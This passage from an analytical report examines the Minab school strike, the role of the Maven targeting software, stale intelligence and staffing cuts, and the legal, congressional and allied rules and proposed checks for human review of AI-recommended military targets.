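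| Staffing cuts | No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | The team would have received this target before the cuts, and would have checked its current use |
| Pace | Officials ignored warnings for "expediency" | Someone shortened or waived a check on this target to meet the schedule |
| Over-trust | Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Someone skipped a check on this target because Maven had raised no alarm |

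The stale entry is the best-supported explanation. Newspapers agree on it, but their anonymous sources were mostly describing the same inquiry, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Old data can cause such a strike without any AI. According to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps in 1999, during the Kosovo war, and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting strike killed three people.

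But the old entry cannot be the whole explanation, because such entries are common enough that the military has procedures for them. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists safeguards that US forces had adopted in recent years, such as using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is military before approving a strike. The targeting process also has an optional vetting stage, which tests the intelligence behind each target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

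Albergotti blames human analysts and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a search would probably have found it too. This is a good argument for using software to check targets, but it doesn't excuse the software officers actually had, which apparently made no such check.

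The term "human error" is also too broad. It covers both an analyst who overlooks a sports field and a general who tells the staff to ignore warnings, but training would help only the analyst. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) holds the institution responsible and begins with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan, including one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people.

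Erfan reports that staffing cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Over ten eight-hour days, ten people could spend 48 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could spend less than five. The cuts may therefore have determined whether a specialist looked at the school at all.

The wrong entry had already been out of date for years when Pete Hegseth took over the Pentagon and ordered the cuts. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there already knew its "no-strike lists" of protected sites were out of date. The cuts ended the office's work on updating the lists.

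### Did the officers trust Maven too much?

According to CNN's sources, officials ignored warnings from software. If the warnings were correct, this was disuse, the opposite of over-trust. Bloomberg's sources instead describe staff who relied on software that gave no warning, which is an error of omission.

Both accounts could be true of different people. A senior officer might have dismissed the age warnings for a whole batch of targets in the target-development platform. Other staff would then have seen the entries in Maven with no sign of a warning, and might reasonably have assumed that someone had checked them. Confirming this would require a record of whether the platform issued a warning for this building, who dismissed it, and what the next person saw.

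The March and September reports on AI also conflict less than they appear to. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Maven may have worked as its designers intended, but staff could still have trusted it to do a job it was not doing. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Erfan. That may fairly describe the company's duties, but some users evidently expected Maven to find such deficiencies.

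Over-trust probably contributed, but the published evidence for it is weaker than for the outdated entry or the failure to verify. It comes mainly from one outlet's anonymous sources, and people inside a military inquiry may find it easier to blame reliance on software than a superior's order. Without Maven, the school would still have been on the target list, and an officer working by hand might also have chosen it. A careful reviewer with a recent photograph would probably have caught the error, with or without Maven, but the pace Maven allowed may have made such a review less likely.

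Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more open sources and must do more to update planned targets before a strike.

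These changes address the right failure, but nobody has published how many outdated entries the new version of Maven misses, and officers may check less now that the software also checks the entries. A test could add old entries for buildings that have since become schools or clinics to a practice list, then count how many of them Maven flags and how many of the rest the reviewers catch.

Maven still cannot correct the official database. An analyst who learns from Maven that a barracks has become a clinic can remove the building from that day's target list, but someone else has to change the database entry. Until that happens, the next American or allied headquarters to use the database may see the building listed as a barracks.

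## Up to December 2026: Rules and checks meant to keep human judgement

The main legal rule for an officer who uses Maven is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

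The protocol binds the states that have ratified it, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual for the American version of the duty.

States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide is therefore required to do less checking than a staff that has had a target on its list for two days. Under the protocol, an attacker who still doubts whether a school has a military use must presume that it does not.

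### Relying on a machine's recommendation

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. Trabucco and Larsen trace this standard to the trial of General Lothar Rendulic at Nuremberg. The judges did not treat the destruction he ordered as criminal, because it fitted what he knew at the time. In a later case about the siege of Sarajevo, a UN tribunal asked what a well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available" could have expected.

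This standard lets a commander rely on software, just as she may rely on an analyst. But her use of the information would be hard to call reasonable if she could have opened last week's photograph and did not. Trabucco and Larsen add that a commander has a duty to disregard a system that keeps producing errors, even when her superiors have ordered her to use it. She can do this only if she knows how often the system is wrong, so they recommend that Danish commanders receive information about each system's training, testing and risks.

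Woodcock and Dorsey fear that the standard itself will weaken. If every headquarters approves targets within minutes, a court may come to see that pace as normal, and checks that used to be feasible will no longer seem so. They argue that the delays software removes also gave people time to doubt and verify.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) argues that software could also raise the standard, because it makes some checks much easier. Planners can choose which data a targeting platform uses and have it flag old entries, so on this view failing to set it up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Courts have not yet settled whether software will raise or lower the standard.

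An individual officer may still escape punishment. The Asser Institute explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. An officer who honestly believed a wrong label is therefore hard to convict, even if his state broke the law. Prosecutors would also need to know what he saw on his screen, and usually only the armed forces have that record.

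### A directive about weapons

The best-known American rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Pentagon policy revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

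American officials have defended its flexibility, arguing that a ship under missile attack needs a different level of judgement from a planned strike on a town. They have also said that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. That is sensible for missile defence, but a targeting officer cannot tell from it whether 20 seconds of review is enough.

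The directive has a larger gap, because it covers weapons but not the software that recommends targets. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon, even if software put those coordinates on a list. An officer could therefore approve hundreds of Maven's recommendations a day without triggering the senior review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons.

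International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would be lawful to use, and Trabucco and Larsen find no consensus on whether this includes decision support. They discuss the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who would include software that is integral to military decisions, could affect whether a state obeys the law, gives commanders intelligence they can act on and contributes to harm on the battlefield. Her criteria would require a review of a program that ranks targets, but probably not of one that only displays fuel stocks.

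Trabucco and Larsen reply that buyers already test such systems extensively. Procurement tests show whether software meets its specification, but a legal review could also check whether a headquarters can verify targets at the pace it plans to work. Neither would necessarily have prevented the Minab strike, because the outdated entry was in a database that Maven used.

### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. It called for the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and for contracts to permit "any lawful use". The contract demand led to the dispute with Anthropic. The strategy also started a project to build AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

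The strategy set up a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. The strategy also says the Pentagon should accept imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend, because moving too slowly is a greater risk. Thirty days also leaves a headquarters little time to learn where a new model fails.

The strategy affected the testing and approval steps that the Pentagon imposes on itself, but it did not repeal Directive 3000.09 and could not change the law of armed conflict. A defence secretary can waive or rewrite those steps without asking Congress, which is the main argument for putting some of them into law.

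### Congress

LawAI reports that Congress's defence act for 2026 requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses and a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI. Neither requirement governs how an officer reviews a target. In June, ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warned that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

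The most developed proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) credit that last requirement to Senator Mark Kelly in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

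The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Today, if a planner notices a clinic on a target list and removes it, other headquarters may never hear about it. With the repository, they could check their own lists for the same mistake.

But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check how systems perform in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association reports. The effect of the final text would depend largely on whether it covers software like Maven or only weapons. The draft bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

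The House Armed Services Committee's bill included sections on reporting AI incidents and updating the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, as well as one on deploying models rapidly. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress had not enacted a final version by early December, so none of these proposals was binding.

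The hearing on 16 September did not change that. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, all from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and none from the Pentagon. The commission is a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but cannot advance bills. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval might not ensure control, because AI reduces the time people have to intervene. The witnesses were concerned about targeting recommendations as well as autonomous weapons.

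Outside experts have continued to press Congress. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in the Senate's efforts to protect civilians. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed questions for members to ask defence officials about AI targeting in *Questions for Congress*.

### Promises between states

Governments have also made international commitments. Most of these cover decision support, but few are legally binding:

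| Commitment | Who accepted it | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | More than 170 states, including 30 of NATO's 32 members | Yes | Yes, when people use it to plan or decide on an attack |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | The United States and more than 50 others, but not China or Russia | No | Yes |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | All NATO members | Politically, but not legally | Yes |
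| REAIM summit documents (2023, 2024 and 2026) | A different group of states each time | No | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI (2024) | 159 states voted for it | No | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | The talks are open to all parties to a treaty on conventional weapons | Only if they produce a treaty, and then only for states that ratify it | No, they concern weapons |

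The Political Declaration is the most useful non-binding text for a headquarters. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, and specifically mentions reducing automation bias. It does not require states to show that the training worked.

NATO's six principles for responsible use of AI are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended effects and switch a system off. An allied officer can cite traceability when she asks where a recommendation came from, but the principle does not entitle her to another state's intelligence.

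Support for REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, has weakened. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague, but China did not endorse the next document, in Seoul. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and neither China nor the United States did. The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

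### One target at an allied headquarters

Suppose Maven, at a NATO headquarters, labels a warehouse beside a port as a missile store with a score of 0.87 and recommends striking it. American staff have nominated the target, and the headquarters has assigned it to two Danish jets. A Danish officer holds the red card, so she can refuse the strike on her country's behalf.

The Danish officer's screen shows green ticks for intelligence, legal review and weapons. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* describes automated systems that act once every component shows green, and warns that they can go wrong in circumstances their designers did not foresee. A chain of human approvals can fail in the same way if each person looks only at the previous tick. To refuse for a good reason, the officer needs to see what each tick is based on.

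She should start with the sources. The file lists a satellite image, an American assessment and a British assessment. If both assessments rely on the image, she has one piece of evidence, and it may show only a roof. Serial numbers on the original observations would let her check whether the assessments share a source without revealing a secret one. An officer cleared by both countries could also tell her how many separate observations there are.

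She also needs to know when a sensor last observed the building and when an analyst last examined its use. In many databases, the most prominent date is when somebody last edited the record. If a clerk corrected the spelling of the port's name yesterday, a six-year-old assessment could look new.

The score of 0.87 is not much help until she knows how often similar recommendations have been right. Suppose staff have checked 50 warehouses with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and 30 were missile stores. She should then start from about a 60 per cent chance that this one is too, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 74 per cent. If those warehouses were all in a desert, even this range may be wrong for one in a Baltic port.

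She should be able to see which other explanations the staff or the software rejected, and why. For example, lorries arriving at night could be delivering either missiles or fish. She should also see which other actions planners considered, such as sending a drone, waiting until the dock workers go home or blocking the road. If the system keeps only its top recommendation, she will have to ask these questions from scratch.

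She cannot test the model in the minutes before take-off, so Denmark would have to test it beforehand, with cases that include Danish ports, and retest it whenever NATO changes the model. Denmark would need the right to submit test cases, but not necessarily access to Palantir's code.

The logs should show a national officer which model and score threshold the staff used, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and how long each reviewer had the evidence open. NATO owns its version of Maven, so its members could agree to give national officers this access. Access would be harder to arrange for targets that come from the American version, because the logs may reveal secret sources. The allies could agree before an operation that each nomination must come with a summary of its log that every participating state may read.

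The officer should not expect a perfect file. Trabucco and Larsen warn that better technology may lead people to demand more certainty and make commanders overly cautious. To make a refusal useful, the officer should state which fact is missing and what would change her mind. For example, if nobody has looked at a building since March, she could ask for a drone to check it and then decide again.

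Even a well-founded refusal may not stop the strike, because the headquarters can give the target to another country's jets. The next officer may see the same green ticks, so the refusal should be passed on with the target. If the Danish officer objected because the evidence is old, staff should answer that objection before anyone strikes. If she refused because Danish policy is stricter than the law requires, another ally may reasonably go ahead.

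### Six checks for a headquarters

A single officer at the end of the process cannot catch everything, so a headquarters needs checks earlier on. The six below would each address a different weakness, but military evidence for them is thin:

| Check | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh, independent look | Several reviewers repeat one mistake | Analysts and sensor time | No known test in a working headquarters |
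| Flags for old data | An outdated record looks current | Delays and too many alerts | US forces have added flags to Maven, but have published no error rate |
| Judging before seeing the advice | The software's label shapes the reviewer's judgement | Slower work, and some good advice rejected | Civilian experiments with mixed results |
| Review time set by stakes | Staff rush the most dangerous decisions | Fewer targets a day | No known military test |
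| Recorded overrides | Approval becomes routine without anyone noticing | Paperwork | No known test of whether it reduces over-trust |
| Exercises with planted errors | Nobody knows how many errors the staff catch | Exercise time and realistic fakes | Airports use a similar method; no known results from allied targeting staffs |

A second reviewer helps most if she has different evidence from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of wrong targets. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. But suppose half of the first reviewer's misses occur because the photograph does not show what is inside the building. A second reviewer with the same photograph will miss all of those too, and about 11 per cent of wrong targets will get past both. Sending a drone to gather new evidence may therefore help more than adding a third reviewer, though drones are often in shorter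 supply than reviewers.

**Flags for old data.** Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former American target analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said that updates took far longer and that senior officials found this acceptable. If most records are overdue, a flag based on age alone will appear on most targets, and staff will learn to dismiss it.

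Software could instead give priority to places that have visibly changed since the last review. At Minab, it would have found many such changes. A headquarters could also block approval until someone adds a newer image and writes down what it shows. Without the note, a hurried officer could satisfy the rule by attaching any recent picture.

**Judging before seeing the advice** is the only one of the six with much experimental support, but the experiments also suggest that people who have committed to an answer may be harder to correct. It is also harder to apply in targeting, because if analysts receive only places that the software has flagged, they know each one was flagged even when the screen hides the label. A headquarters could mix in an equal number of unflagged places, but this would double the work. It might be worth doing for a sample of targets, or for those near homes and schools.

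**Review time set by stakes.** ARI argues that short decision windows and automation bias turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Giving high-stakes targets more review time would require staff to decide which targets are high-stakes before examining them. A school that the database lists as part of a naval base looks like a routine military target, so it gets a short review, when a longer one might find the database error.

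Staff should therefore set the minimum review time according to who could die if the label is wrong. A building within 100 metres of homes would get a long review whatever its label in the database, while a vehicle in an empty field could get a shorter one. Reviewers may not use the time well, so the rule should also specify what they have to compare.

If a record of overrides shows that staff rejected two of 400 recommendations, the software may be excellent or staff may have stopped checking its output. A commander cannot tell which from the record, but can see whether rejections fell after the tempo of operations increased, or whether one shift never rejects anything. If staff must give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation, they should also have to give one for approving it, at least for a random sample, so that they do not approve simply to save effort.

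A headquarters could plant errors in its exercises, such as outdated buildings, duplicate reports and clinics missing from the map, and measure how many of them officers catch. Airport security managers already test their staff this way by showing fake images of weapons on X-ray screens. The exercises should also include strange-looking recommendations that are correct, because otherwise officers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

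One exercise will not be enough to measure performance precisely. If staff catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82 and 95 per cent. NATO already uses Maven to write exercises, so its training centres could reuse the same cases across headquarters and pool the results. They should keep the planted errors out of live target lists, where a missed error could lead to a real strike.

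### When waiting costs lives

Commanders can object, sometimes correctly, that people may die while staff carry out these checks. A launcher that survives another hour may fire at a town, and an allied crew may die because a warning came late. Deaths caused by delay should be counted as well as those caused by acting too soon.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a suspected launcher site is a building with 40 civilians inside, and that a strike would kill them all. Striking at once would kill two civilians on average. A drone could check the site within an hour and catch four in five such errors, saving 1.6 lives on average. But if the launcher is real and fires during that hour, it will kill ten people. Assume that the drone check never misidentifies a real launcher as something harmless.

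| Chance that a real launcher fires within the hour | Average deaths from waiting | Average deaths prevented by the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 17% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 1.6 |

On these numbers, waiting saves lives if the chance of a launch is below about 17 per cent. The law also requires the commander to consider whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so she cannot decide just by adding up deaths. But the example shows why an hour's check can be feasible for one target and not for another.

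The probabilities are guesses, and an officer eager to strike can always guess that the launcher is about to fire. A headquarters can limit this by agreeing in advance what evidence justifies the faster procedure, such as a launcher raising its missile. Afterwards it should examine a sample of the cases where officers used that procedure to see whether the danger was as urgent as they thought.

The argument about delay is much weaker for fixed buildings. A commander may still want to hit many of them on the first morning, before the enemy can move people and equipment out. But most will have been on a list for months or years, so staff can do the slow checks before the operation begins and use the last hours to look for recent changes.
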